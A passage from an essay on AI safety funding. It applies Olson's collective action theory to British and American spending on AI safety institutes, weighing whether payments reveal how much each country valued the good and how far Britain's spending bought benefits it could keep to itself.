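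A defender of Olson could reply that Britain was the "larger" country in his sense because its government valued the good more. In the simple model where contributions add up, two countries both pay only if they put the same dollar value on the good. On that model, the figures would mean that the US government valued AI safety no more than the British government did, although the US economy was eight times as large. Congress may have seen it that way. But if a country's payments are the only evidence of how much it values the good, the theory can explain any result. Testing it would require a separate measure of what each country stood to gain, such as the cost of an AI accident to its economy, and nobody could estimate that reliably in 2024.

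Finally, much of the benefit may not have been shared with other countries. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, explains that the collective action problem countries face depends on whether they can exclude others from the benefits and whether success requires one actor or several. Part of Britain's money bought early access to models and other benefits it could keep to itself, so its high ratio overstates how much it gave to others. Some American spending also bought benefits of this kind. Even if only a tenth of the British institute's budget had produced shared benefits, and all of the American institute's had, the British ratio would still have been five times the American one.
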